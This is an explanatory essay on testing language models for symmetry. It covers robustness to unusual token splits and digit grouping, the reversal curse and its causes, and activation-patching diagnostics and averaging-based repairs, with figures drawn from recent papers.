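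To split new text, the tokenizer starts from single bytes and makes the joins it learned, in the order it learned them. If the joins include t + h and then th + e, the word "the" goes from t|h|e to th|e to a single token. This produces the same split every time, called the canonical split, so models normally train only on canonical splits. But t|h|e and th|e are still valid ways to write the word, because every piece is in the tokenizer's vocabulary.

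*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of splitting "revolution" using a token list that contains the single letters plus *re*, *ol*, *ution* and *revolution*. The canonical split is the whole word. In the other splits, *re*, *ol* and *ution* can each stay whole or be broken into letters, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 more splits, or nine in all. Ten such words in a row would have 9¹⁰ splits, about 3.5 billion. Real lists contain far more tokens, and *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) reports that even "Hello, world" has hundreds of encodings.

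Few transformations preserve meaning as clearly as retokenization. A program can join the tokens and confirm that the text is unchanged, so the test needs no entailment filter or bilingual reader. The difficulty can still change, because finer splits make the input longer and the model has had little or no training on them.

Ordinary users don't send unusual splits, because the tokenizer always produces the canonical one. But Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) point out in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* that developers sometimes trim or replace a tokenizer after training, which changes how the same text is split. Ghosh and Jyothi also use the test to measure how much a model's ability depends on its tokenizer.

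### How to sample a split

A simple way to get other splits is to skip some of the joins at random, a method called BPE-dropout. It heavily favours a few splits. When Cognetta, Zouhar and Okazaki (2024), in *Distributional Properties of Subword Regularization*, skipped joins with a probability of 10%, "tokenization" came out as its canonical split, to|ken|ization, in 97.77% of draws. A tester using that setting would mostly be comparing the canonical split with itself.

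*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that makes every split equally likely. It counts the ways to finish the word after each possible next token and chooses among those tokens in proportion to the counts. In the "revolution" example, one split uses the whole word, four begin with *re* and four begin with *r*, so the method picks these first tokens with probabilities 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9. After *re* and *v*, it chooses with equal probability between *ol* and *o*, and later between *ution* and *u*. The split re|v|ol|ution therefore has probability 4/9 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/9, the same as the whole word. Choosing equally among the three first tokens would select the whole word a third of the time.

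Zheng and colleagues split each canonical token separately, so their versions only add boundaries. Ghosh and Jyothi sample from all possible splits, including splits whose tokens cross canonical boundaries. Both studies also test character-level splits, in which every character is its own token. A character-level split needs no sampling and is the finest split possible for ordinary English text.

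### Results in English

Zheng and colleagues tested three models on 20 benchmarks, including science questions, trivia and school mathematics. The table shows what share of its canonical score each model kept on average.

| Model | Random splits, all tasks | Random splits, multiple choice | Random splits, short answers | Character-level splits, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 92.4% | 94.6% | 90.8% |
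| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 85.6% | 90.3% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 71.2% | 75.4% | 62.0% |

The models did slightly better when they wrote an answer than when they picked an option. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because models write their own answers in canonical tokens even after an unusually split question, so they soon have some normally tokenized text to build on.

These percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because a model that only guessed would still keep part of its score. On one set of easy science questions, mostly with four options, OLMo's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 48.4% under random splits. It kept 57% of its score but only about 39% of its advantage over guessing. Llama's accuracy rose by two points on a set of two-option questions about pronouns, but its original score there was only 59.6%, less than ten points above guessing.

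Within a family of models, larger models lose much less accuracy when text is split into single characters, but size alone does not explain robustness. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave several models the same easy science questions split into single-character tokens. Accuracy fell by 24.5 points for the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 points for the 3-billion model and 2.3 points for the 7-billion model. But Mistral-7B, an early model about the same size as the largest of these, fell from 83.5% to 25.1%, which is what guessing would give.

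### The role of instruction tuning

The models in the table had all gone through post-training. Zheng and colleagues also tested *base models*, which are trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. Given an instruction one character at a time, the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 produced broken text. At most 32% of the words in their output were among the 10,000 most common English words. One response to a user who liked having guests began "I aam glade tio hear", so the model had apparently extracted some meaning from the request.

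Most of the improvement came in the first stage of post-training, when developers train the model on example instructions and responses. To find out which part of this stage mattered, Zheng and colleagues trained a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, in five ways. The spelling score is the share of common words in the model's output.

| Training | Coherent answers to character-level input? |
|---|---|
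| Normal instruction tuning | Yes (spelling score 0.79) |
| The model also learns to predict the instruction | Yes |
| Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels replace the usual markers | Yes |
| No markers between instruction and response | No (0.07) |
| Usual markers, but between two parts of one continuous text | No (0.18) |

The model needed examples that had the instruction and the response as distinct turns, separated by a marker.

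Zheng and colleagues suggest this happens because models understand unusually split words but take them for misspellings. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it adds misspellings of its own. An instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently no matter how badly the user writes.

Two further tests on Llama-3.1-8B support the explanation. The base model correctly repeated a word given letter by letter 90.8% of the time, and the instruction-tuned model did so 92.0% of the time. Both did poorly when they were given a misspelled word in normal tokens and a correctly spelled word in single letters, and asked which was misspelled. The base model scored 48.2% and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, where guessing gives 50%. If each model answered 500 such questions, one for each word in the sample, the higher score is slightly better than chance, but that model still chose the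 correctly spelled word 44% of the time.

A more direct check would be to give base models text with real misspellings, split into canonical tokens. If the explanation is right, their output should break down in much the same way.

Safety training may carry over to unusual encodings less well than task ability does.

### When another split works better

Llama 3.1's tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100|000|0. People group digits from the right, as in 1|000|000. Zheng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 1,000 addition and subtraction problems with ten-digit numbers. It solved 36.5% with the default split and 70.2% when they grouped the digits from the right.

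One of their additions shows why the grouping could matter:

```
From the left:     849|207|991|3  +  487|727|848|2  =  133|693|583|95
From the right:    8|492|079|913  +  4|877|278|482  =  13|369|358|395
```

When digits are grouped from the right, the last group of the answer depends only on the last groups of the two numbers. Here, 913 + 482 = 1,395, so the answer's last group is 395, with 1 carried. When digits are grouped from the left, the answer's groups cover different decimal places from those of the two numbers, because the answer has one more digit. The answer's first group, 133, ends at the hundred millions, while the first number's first group, 849, ends at the ten millions.

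An earlier study of OpenAI models, Singh and Strouse's *Tokenization counts* (2024), found errors that fit this account. Grouping digits from the left did little harm to GPT-3.5 when the answer had as many digits as one of the numbers being added. When the answer had more digits than either number, the model got only 8.25% of the problems right. In nearly all its wrong answers to these problems, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. Zheng and colleagues regrouped the digits in the question but let the model choose the tokens of its answer, so misaligned groups may not explain their whole result.

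The problem does not affect every model. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models give each digit its own token, so their digits cannot be grouped differently. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models, by contrast, have tokens for every number of up to three digits.

Llama-3.1-8B also did better on three other tasks when the input was split into characters:

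| Task | Canonical split | Character-level split |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Think of words whose initials spell a given string | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choose the right description of some code | 68.6% | 82.9% |

Zheng and colleagues built these tasks because they expected finer splits to help, so the results do not measure how often finer splits help in general. On CUTE, an existing benchmark of tasks such as rearranging letters and words, character-level splits lowered the same model's accuracy from 68.0% to 52.7%. The gain on code is hard to explain, since choosing a description does not obviously require attention to single letters.

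A model sometimes performs better with a non-canonical tokenization, even though it was trained on the canonical one. On ten-digit arithmetic, Llama's score with canonical tokenization is about half what it can achieve when the same text is split differently. The capability-loss rate would not capture these gains, so a tester should report them as well as losses.

### Results in 27 languages

English is an easy case for most tokenizers because it usually makes up much of the text developers use to build the list of tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the test in 27 languages on six tasks, including school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge. They split the whole prompt, including the answer options, at random five times and averaged the results. The drops in the table are relative to each model's canonical score.

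| Model | Average canonical score | Drop under random splits | Drop under character-level splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama's 23.8% loss is about twice its loss in Zheng and colleagues' English tests, but the two studies used different tasks and sampled from different sets of splits. Comparing languages within one study is safer. On translated science questions, the models handled finer splits better in English than in languages such as Basque, Dutch and Hungarian.

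Ghosh and Jyothi report larger losses in languages with higher *fragmentation*, the average number of tokens per word in the canonical split. In their regression, English questions with one more token per word had about a third of the odds of a correct answer under a random split, after controlling for whether the model solved the canonical version. The link was much weaker in Basque and Italian. The regression compares questions within a language, so it cannot show that fragmentation causes the differences between languages. Fragmented languages also tend to have less training data, which could itself make a model less robust.

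Longer inputs could also cause some of the loss. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi used only splits with nearly the same number of tokens as the canonical one. With splits up to 5% longer, accuracy on the science questions still fell by an average of 2.8 points across 24 languages, including 7.8 points in Hungarian and 0.1 in English. The position of the boundaries therefore matters even when length hardly changes. The canonical scores in this check appear to be Qwen's, and Qwen lost about 6.7 points on the same benchmark under ordinary random splits. Splits of nearly the same length may also move few boundaries, so the check doesn't show how much of the full loss comes from length.

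A small loss can also mean that the test had little to change. Qwen's tokenizer already breaks Gujarati almost into single characters, so a typical sentence has roughly 13 possible splits, compared with about 10⁶⁰ for Gemma's. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore left Gujarati and eight similar languages out of their main results. Qwen's accuracy on Gujarati science questions fell only from 54.3% to 52.6% under random splits, but that is weak evidence of robustness. Testers should publish the number of possible splits, or at least the number of tokens per word, next to each language's loss.

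### Closed models and indirect tests

All these direct tests used fairly small open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. A tester can run an open model on any sequence of tokens, but most public interfaces to closed models accept only text and split it into tokens automatically.

Larger models may well lose less under random splits. Ghosh and Jyothi found that the loss fell from 14.6% in the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 10.8% in the 14-billion version on reading comprehension, and from 21.1% to 16.2% on mathematics. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, the smallest version seemed to improve by more than a quarter under random splits, because it often failed to follow the instructions for answering. Testing the largest open models would show whether the trend continues among them, but not whether it holds for closed models.

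With a closed model, testers can change the tokens only by changing the text. Singh and Strouse did this by adding commas to numbers. Writing 8302080 as 8,302,080 forces the tokenizer to group the digits from the right. The commas raised accuracy on additions from 75.6% to 97.8% for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and from 84.4% to 98.9% for the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

The commas might have helped for other reasons, so Singh and Strouse ran two kinds of control on GPT-3.5:

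- **Familiar formatting.** People often write large numbers with commas, so the model may simply have seen more of them. But spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs in the same places worked about as well.
- **More tokens.** Extra tokens give a model more steps of computation. But separators that kept the groups running from the left did not help, and neither did extra spaces around the plus and equals signs.

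Together these controls make a good case that the grouping itself mattered. Indirect tests seldom have such convincing controls.

In code, an added space often changes the tokens but not what the program does. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) applied 18 rules for adding spaces and six for changing the style of names, such as `sortedLst` to `sorted_lst`. It tested nine open models with up to 70 billion parameters on fixing, describing and translating code. Averaged over the models, no rule changed accuracy by more than 2.9 percentage points. But when a rule altered a program, the result switched between right and wrong 8.3% of the time for spaces and 9.3% for names.

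The unusual formatting, rather than the different tokens, may have caused some of these flips. Java programmers almost always write empty brackets as `()`. Li and colleagues found about 144 million examples on GitHub, compared with 195,000 of `( )`. Adding this space was one of the more disruptive changes.

Flips were more common when a change split a name into different tokens. For the largest DeepSeek model, the flip rate under the naming rules was 10.8% in programs where this happened and 6.6% in the others. This supports the tokenization explanation, but programs with more names have more chances to be affected and may also be harder. Because Li and colleagues ran the models deterministically, the best control would be other harmless edits that are just as rare but change the tokens less.

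Spelling out a word, as in "s t r a w b e r r y", has similar problems. It gives the model separate letters but also adds spaces, and a reader might take the result for a list of letters or a deliberate puzzle. If accuracy drops, the cause could be the tokens, the rare format or a different reading of the question. Before using such an edit on a closed model, a tester can try it on an open one and compare it with changing the tokens directly on the same questions. If the two changes cause failures on different questions, the edit is a poor substitute for the direct test.

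## Tracing an asymmetry to its cause inside the model

Tupper and Shahriari (2016) proved in *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* that if a symmetry changes neither the training data nor the learning algorithm, the trained model respects it. So when a trained model treats two equivalent inputs differently, the cause must lie in the training data or the learning algorithm.

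### The theorem and the possible causes

Let L(D, w) be the score that a learning algorithm gives to an input w after training on the data D, and let σ be a reversible transformation of the inputs. The theorem has two conditions:

- The data are unchanged: transforming every training example and keeping its label gives the same dataset, so σ(D) = D.
- The algorithm is unchanged: if we transform the training data and the test input together, the score stays the same, so L(σ(D), σ(w)) = L(D, w).

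The proof takes two steps:

L(D, w) = L(σ(D), σ(w)) = L(D, σ(w))

The first step uses the condition on the algorithm, and the second replaces σ(D) with D.

Tupper and Shahriari used the theorem to show that some algorithms cannot learn a rule that people find obvious. Suppose a two-letter word is valid if its letters match, so AA is valid and GA is not, and the training data contain no word with Y or Z in second place. Swapping Y and Z in second place leaves the data unchanged, but it turns YY into YZ. A simple neural network that receives each letter by having one of 26 inputs switched on has nothing built in that distinguishes Y from Z, so on average it must give YY and YZ the same score, although only YY is valid. When the two researchers trained such networks on words made from the letters A to X, AA scored close to 1. YY and ZZ averaged about 0.3, no better than YZ, and adding layers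 did not help.

Those networks respected a symmetry that the right answer lacks. A symmetry test finds the opposite fault, where the model breaks a symmetry that the right answer has. Read backwards, the theorem implies that at least one of its conditions failed, which leaves four possible causes:

1. The training data. Models normally train only on canonical token splits, for example.
2. The architecture or the input encoding. Leela's input format makes colour-swapped chess positions look almost identical to the network, but does nothing similar for rotated ones.
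3. The training procedure. A model that learns by predicting the next word gets no direct practice at predicting the previous one.
4. Chance. Training usually starts from random parameters, and the theorem then applies only to the average over many training runs. A single run may favour one version by luck.

A rerun control cannot show whether an asymmetry arose by chance during training, because every rerun uses the same trained parameters. To check, the tester would have to train the model again from a different random start, which is practical only for small models. The theorem also doesn't identify which irregularity caused the asymmetry. Real training data are never perfectly symmetrical, and many of their irregularities may be harmless.

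### The reversal curse

Researchers have examined most of these causes for the *reversal curse*, in which a model trained on "A is B" often cannot produce A when asked about B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues demonstrated it in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) by training GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked who composed the work, but gave the right description only 0.1% of the time when asked who Uriah Hawthorne was. When the name came first in training and the question started from the description, the right name was no more probable than a random one.

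The same problem appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named correctly, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Testing only the pairs it had solved in one direction inflates the gap, as it does for the capability-loss rate, but chance could hardly explain so large a drop, because GPT-4 had ten attempts at each question and needed only one success. Berglund and colleagues also considered whether post-training had taught GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals. They tested base versions of Llama, which had no such training, and found a gap in the same direction.

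A model such as GPT-4 can easily infer "B is A" when the prompt contains "A is B". It has difficulty when it has to retrieve "A is B" from its parameters.

Early explanations pointed to both the data and the training procedure. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argued that even training on the whole internet would not solve the problem, because most facts are rare and may never appear in the less common order. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns to predict the next word, with GLM, which learns to fill in gaps in a text. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%.

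Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove that next-word training produces the curse in a simplified one-layer model. The model's knowledge amounts to a table of association strengths between input words and output words. Suppose it learns that Alice's husband is Bob and Carol's husband is Dan. Training makes the association from Alice to Bob stronger than the one from Alice to Dan. But no training example asks for a prediction from Bob, so his associations with Alice and Carol stay equal:

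score(Alice, given Bob and "wife") − score(Carol, given Bob and "wife") = 0

The two-letter words failed for much the same reason. Neither Bob nor Dan appears as an input in the training data, so swapping them as inputs changes nothing. The trained model therefore has no basis for answering "Who is Bob's wife?" and "Who is Dan's wife?" differently.

The proof does not carry over directly to full-size models, because they have many layers and the names they learn appear in many other sentences. It also does not make the curse inevitable. After Ma and colleagues added sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which never link Bob to Alice directly, a model with 1 billion parameters answered about 50% of the reversed questions, up from almost none. Accuracy also depended on the input encoding, and was close to 100% when each "name" was a one-token number but about 10% for three-token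 names.

### Word order or missing logic?

A model might fail on reversed family relations because it has not learned that "father" and "son" are inverses. Or it might have learned this but be unable to retrieve names in the opposite order. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* by training small models from scratch on invented families. For the test families, the training text contained only "A is the father of B".

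| Question | Answer | Needs the inverse relation? | Reverses the order of the names? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the son of A? | B | Yes | No |
| Who is the father of B? | A | No | Yes |

With suitable training, the models correctly answered more than 95% of questions of the first kind. They did far worse when the names were reversed, even if the question used the same relation as the training text. The gap was similar for symmetrical relations such as "friend", which have no separate inverse to learn, so the main obstacle was word order.

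Zhu and colleagues also trained on facts about people's jobs written in both orders, and the gap almost disappeared for those facts. The job facts differ from the family facts in type as well as order, so family facts written in both orders would have been a better control. Most of the results come from a single training run with template sentences. Chance could affect individual figures, but it is unlikely to explain a gap that appeared across many settings.

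The curse is also weaker in masked diffusion models, which learn by filling in hidden words anywhere in a text. The usual explanation is that these models practise using words on both sides of a gap, but Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that this is incomplete. Hiding A in "A is B" teaches the model to find A when B comes after the gap, but in the reversed question B comes before it.

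Jeon and colleagues attribute the transfer between positions to the model's architecture. In a one-layer model, B contributes α × Y to the score for A, where α is the attention weight, which depends on B's position, and Y is the stored association, which is the same wherever B appears. Training with B on the right increases Y, which the model also uses when B is on the left. Changing how the model encoded positions affected the transfer as the theory predicted. The proof about α relies on simplifying assumptions, but two larger diffusion models showed patterns consistent with it.

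### Correct in both directions, stored twice

A model that answers in both directions may still store the two directions separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) used three tests to look inside models trained with some words hidden, a method that had reduced or removed the reversal curse.

The first was an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one ingredient to see whether it is necessary. Normal training sometimes hid A and sometimes hid B, and the models answered between 16.7% and 100% of reversed questions correctly, depending on the dataset and method. When training never hid A, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets. This is strong evidence that the models needed practice at predicting A from other words, but it does not show how they store what they learned.

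For the second test, the researchers compared the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer, using *cosine distance*, which depends on the angle between two lists. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart on average across 20 facts. But the model was about to produce B in one case and A in the other, so its activations would differ somewhat even if both answers came from a single stored fact.

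The third test checked whether the model reverses facts using a standard operation. If it did, subtracting the activations for a reversed fact from those for the original might give a recognisable pattern. The researchers trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to distinguish these differences from the differences between two separate facts. With one training method, the probe could not tell reversals from unrelated facts. With the other, it mainly confused reversals with other facts about the same subject. A linear probe can miss more complicated relationships, so these results do not rule out a shared mechanism.

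Comparing the two training methods is even harder because one used BERT-Large and the other used Gemma-3 4B, a much larger model with a different design. The paper is also inconsistent about which method groups facts more strongly by subject.

The three tests make separate storage plausible, and the ablation is the most convincing. The result also fits the theory of Jeon and colleagues, in which the association from B to A works wherever B appears, but the association from A to B is a different number that the model has to learn separately.

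### Missing knowledge or missing access?

A wrong answer to a reversed question may mean that the model never stored the fact, or that it stored the fact but could not retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tried to separate these cases in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it when given the article text that came before it. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in the original order and two reversed. The model had eight attempts at each question and had to get more than half of the gradable answers right.

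GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since replaced by newer models, had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning first, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. The definitions exaggerate this gap, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as known only if it answered all four questions correctly. The preceding text may also have helped the models guess.

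Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked in the original order and 74% in reverse. When the questions were multiple-choice, the reversed ones were no harder for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but cannot always recall it.

But a model can answer a reversed multiple-choice question using only the forward association. In one example, the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If Oasis is among the four options, the model can check where each band first played and pick the one that matches. Reasoning reduced GPT-5's gap between the two directions from 9 points to 2, and it could work the same way, with the model proposing bands and checking each one. These results show that the model has a usable record of the fact, but not that it has stored a link from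 the club to the band.

### Three tests to run before looking inside

**A tester can vary how often the fact appears in the training data.** If an asymmetry is large for rare facts and small for common ones, the data are a likely cause. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages they used. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share of facts stored fell from 99.5% for the most visited pages to 94.5% for the least visited, while recall of the stored facts fell much more, from 84.6% to 63.3%. Page visits are only a rough guide to frequency in the training data, and rare facts may be harder for other reasons. Controlling the training text, as Oji and colleagues did in Persian, gives much stronger evidence. For a reversal test, the tester should count how often each order appears, because a fact can be common in one order and absent in the other.

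**Comparing the base and tuned models.** An asymmetry that appears only after post-training probably came from it. Tuning can also remove a weakness, as it did for unusual token splits. *PolyFact* (2026) describes a Spanish question whose answer was "Londres". In the later layers of the base model, "London" ranked high among the possible answers, but "Londres" ranked low. After training that rewarded consistency between languages, "Londres" ranked above "London". The base model had apparently retrieved the fact but failed to express it in Spanish.

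A better score after tuning does not prove that tuning taught the model new facts. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, improved recall of facts that were absent from the tuning data. The average relative gain was about 27%, even though the models answered without reasoning first.

**Another test is to give hints that do not contain the answer.** *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that models rarely answered consistently across languages when they failed to match the different languages' names for the same person or thing. Prompts that helped them match the names made their recall more consistent. Letting the model reason is another kind of hint. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that thinking-optimised models had stored but could not recall directly,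 compared with 5–20% of the facts they had not stored.

*Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds that writing more tokens during reasoning gives a model extra computation, and that recalling related facts can lead it to the right one. Inventing false facts along the way made the final answer less accurate, so a failed hint does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

The tester should give the hints with the canonical questions too, a control that was missing from the experiment with solution openings for renamed Putnam problems.

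### Comparing activations across an orbit

A tester with access to a model's internals can record its activations on two versions of a question and see where the activations start to differ. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) did this in *Fragile Reasoning* with 677 pairs of school mathematics problems. The second version had different names or number formats, such as "5 dollars" instead of "$5". Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters solved the first version but missed the second in 28.8% to 45.1% of pairs.

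Han and colleagues first used a *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which word the model would predict there. In all three models, the predictions diverged earlier in pairs where the answer changed from right to wrong. In Mistral-7B, they diverged at layer 9.1 on average, compared with layer 11.6 in the other pairs. The layer of divergence only weakly predicted individual failures. A second measure tracked how consistently the difference grew from layer to layer. At its best, it ranked a random failure above a random stable pair 67.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

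A difference in activations may not cause the failure, so Han and colleagues also used *activation patching*. They reran the failed version with some of its activations replaced by those from the successful version, and checked whether the answer became right. Patching corrected 43 of 60 failures in Llama-3-8B, 3 of 60 in Mistral-7B and none of 60 in Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that Llama's failures pass through a narrow pathway, while those of the other two are spread across the model.

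I doubt that these figures establish such a sharp contrast. If two prompts line up token by token, replacing every changed token's activations at the start of the model almost recreates the original prompt, so it should nearly always restore the original answer. A result of zero in 60 may mean that the patches covered only part of the difference between the prompts, or that the tokens did not line up. Testers should run this patch before interpreting any other. They should also try patching in activations from an unrelated problem, because testing about 30 layers gives a borderline answer many chances to change.

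Many failures that seem to have different causes may occur because the model only narrowly favoured the right answer to begin with. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) studied six ways of rewriting the same questions. Two of the best predictors of which right answers would become wrong were how strongly the model had first favoured the right answer and how far the rewrite moved its activations. These predictors also worked for types of rewriting that the researchers had not used to develop the prediction. The underlying problem may therefore not be the specific edit a tester used.

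Patching can still narrow the search. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) patched a model's activations on reordered questions in Hindi and Malayalam, and the most useful layers were mainly between 5 and 25. But a successful patch does not establish that the fault began where the patch was applied, because the necessary information may just pass through that point. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) similarly argues that agreement between a model's answers and its internal measurements supports a diagnosis but does not prove that only one mechanism could be responsible.

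### Does a failure show that a model only matches patterns?

People often take a failed symmetry test as proof that a model has memorised patterns and has no general ability. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) make the related inference that GPT-3, an early language model, used different algorithms for two sums with the same numbers. In all three trials of each sum, it correctly gave 9 as the total for 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese.

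That is possible, but a single algorithm could produce the same results. The model might have misread one of the numbers before adding them, or added them correctly and then written the wrong total. To test this in an open model with the same fault, we could patch the activations for the three numbers from the pencil problem into the animal problem. If the model then answered 9, its later steps could evidently add animals correctly, so the mistake must have arisen earlier.

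The pattern-matching argument assumes that a model with a general ability would succeed on every version of a task. The reversal curse is a counterexample. A model may fail to recall a fact in reverse even though it can reverse the same fact when the prompt states it. The failure is good evidence that the model's *recall* depends on word order, but poor evidence that it does not understand inverse relations.

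Whether a model learns a general rule can also depend on details of its training. Zhu and colleagues gave models a prompt stating that one unfamiliar person was another's father, then asked them to complete the inverse statement. A model trained on 10,000 families described with one text template each succeeded 13.5% of the time, while a model of the same design trained with ten templates for each family succeeded 95%. Even the second model may have used a shortcut, by learning to copy the other name in the prompt.

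A failed symmetry test, with the right controls, supports only the conclusion that the model's behaviour depends on something that should not matter. To argue that the ability itself is missing, a tester should show that the failure persists even when the model has more time to reason, the relevant facts and useful hints. For the strongest case, the tester should also explain why the model could not have learned the rule, as in the example of the two-letter words.

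### Why matching answers do not prove a shared mechanism

Passing a symmetry test does not show that a model handles both versions the same way. Kumar and colleagues demonstrate this with two small neural networks that draw practically the same image of a nearly symmetrical skull. Each network receives the position of a point and returns its colour. Website users bred one network by repeatedly choosing images they liked, and the researchers trained the other to copy its output.

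In the bred network, the symmetry appeared in early layers, and changing a single connection usually altered both sides of the skull. In the trained copy, the symmetry appeared only in the final layer, and changing a connection almost always distorted the two sides differently. No symmetry test on the finished images could have revealed this difference. The networks are tiny compared with a language model, so they show that such hidden differences are possible, not that they are common.

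The experiment also suggests a better test for shared mechanisms, which is to change the model's handling of one version and see whether the other changes too. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) applied this idea to facts in several languages. Removing a component that the languages shared made the model forget the facts in all of them, while removing a component specific to one language mainly affected that language. The same fact can therefore depend on both shared and language-specific parts of a model.

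Other studies of language models also find partial sharing. Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes uses concepts common to several languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found shared representations even in models whose training data had no dominant language. Changing a small set of language features near the end of the network switched the output language.

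Grammar shows a similar mixture. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examined how five families of models match verbs to their subjects in 29 languages. The internal components responsible overlapped only partly between languages. The overlap depended less on which languages were compared than on whether both require the verb's form to mark the agreement.

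## Repairing an asymmetry, and what repair can hide

Developers can often remove an asymmetry without knowing its cause. They can ask the model several versions of a question and combine the answers, train it on transformed examples, build the symmetry into its architecture, or convert every input to one canonical form before the model receives it.

| Repair | Cost | Guarantee that answers agree |
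|---|---|---|
| Averaging over the orbit | One run of the model per version | Exact over a whole group of transformations, approximate over a sample |
| Training on transformed examples | Extra training, then one run per question | None |
| Building in the symmetry | About one run per question, but requires access to the model's internals | Exact for that symmetry |
| Rewriting to a canonical form | One run per question, plus the rewriting | Exact if the rewriting turns every version into the same text |

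None of these guarantees that the answers are right.

### Why averaging works, and why rotations are not enough

Let G be a *group* of transformations, such as all 24 ways to reorder four options. Applying one member of a group after another always gives a member of the group, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. Let f(x) be the model's scores for the possible answers to x, and let F be the average of those scores over the group:

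F(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(g·x), summed over every g in G

Suppose the input has already undergone a transformation h from the same group. Then:

F(h·x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(gh·x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(g·x) = F(x)

The middle step works because gh runs through every member of the group exactly once as g does, so both averages cover the same versions. When the answer should change with the input, averaging without first undoing that change ruins the result. Tahmasebi and Weber asked Qwen2.5-7B science questions with the answer options in 16 orders and took a vote. Accuracy was 94.6% when they matched each letter to its option before counting votes, and 24.4%, about chance, when they counted the letters without matching them.

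The proof requires averaging over the whole group, but many testers average only over the four rotations. Rotating the list "heat, light, solar, electrical" never produces the reversed list. A model might always pick the option listed just after "heat", going back to the top if "heat" comes last. It would pick "light" in all four rotations of the original list and "electrical" in all four rotations of the reversed one, so averaging over rotations would leave both answers unchanged.

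Khan and colleagues measured how much sensitivity this leaves in real models. They averaged a model's answers over the four rotations of the original order, did the same for the reversed order, and compared the results. Averaging reduced disagreement between the two orders from 42% to 19% of questions for Qwen3-0.6B and from 28% to 15% for Qwen3-1.7B. It also raised accuracy by 5.3 and 3.8 points, respectively. The models did not choose answers at random, so chance cannot explain the remaining disagreement.

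Paraphrases cause a similar problem because a paraphrase of a paraphrase is usually a new sentence. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) gives the example of a forecaster that assigns 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to its paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that. Averaging each of the first two forecasts with the forecast for its paraphrase gives about 0.55 and 0.65, which are as far apart as before.

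### How many versions are enough

A full average is out of the question for an orbit as large as the numberings of a 20-node graph. Tahmasebi and Weber call their solution *test-time symmetrization*. It averages over a random sample of m versions, and they prove that the necessary sample grows only with the logarithm of the size of the group. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

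(8/3) √( ln(|G|/δ) / m )

The error is the typical distance from the full average, divided by how much the model's scores vary over the orbit. For the 20-node graph, this formula requires about 1,300 versions to guarantee an error below one half with 95% probability. The measured error was close to 1/√m for m versions, so four versions would bring it to about one half. The guarantee applies to the average over starting versions, so a particular version can still give a different answer.

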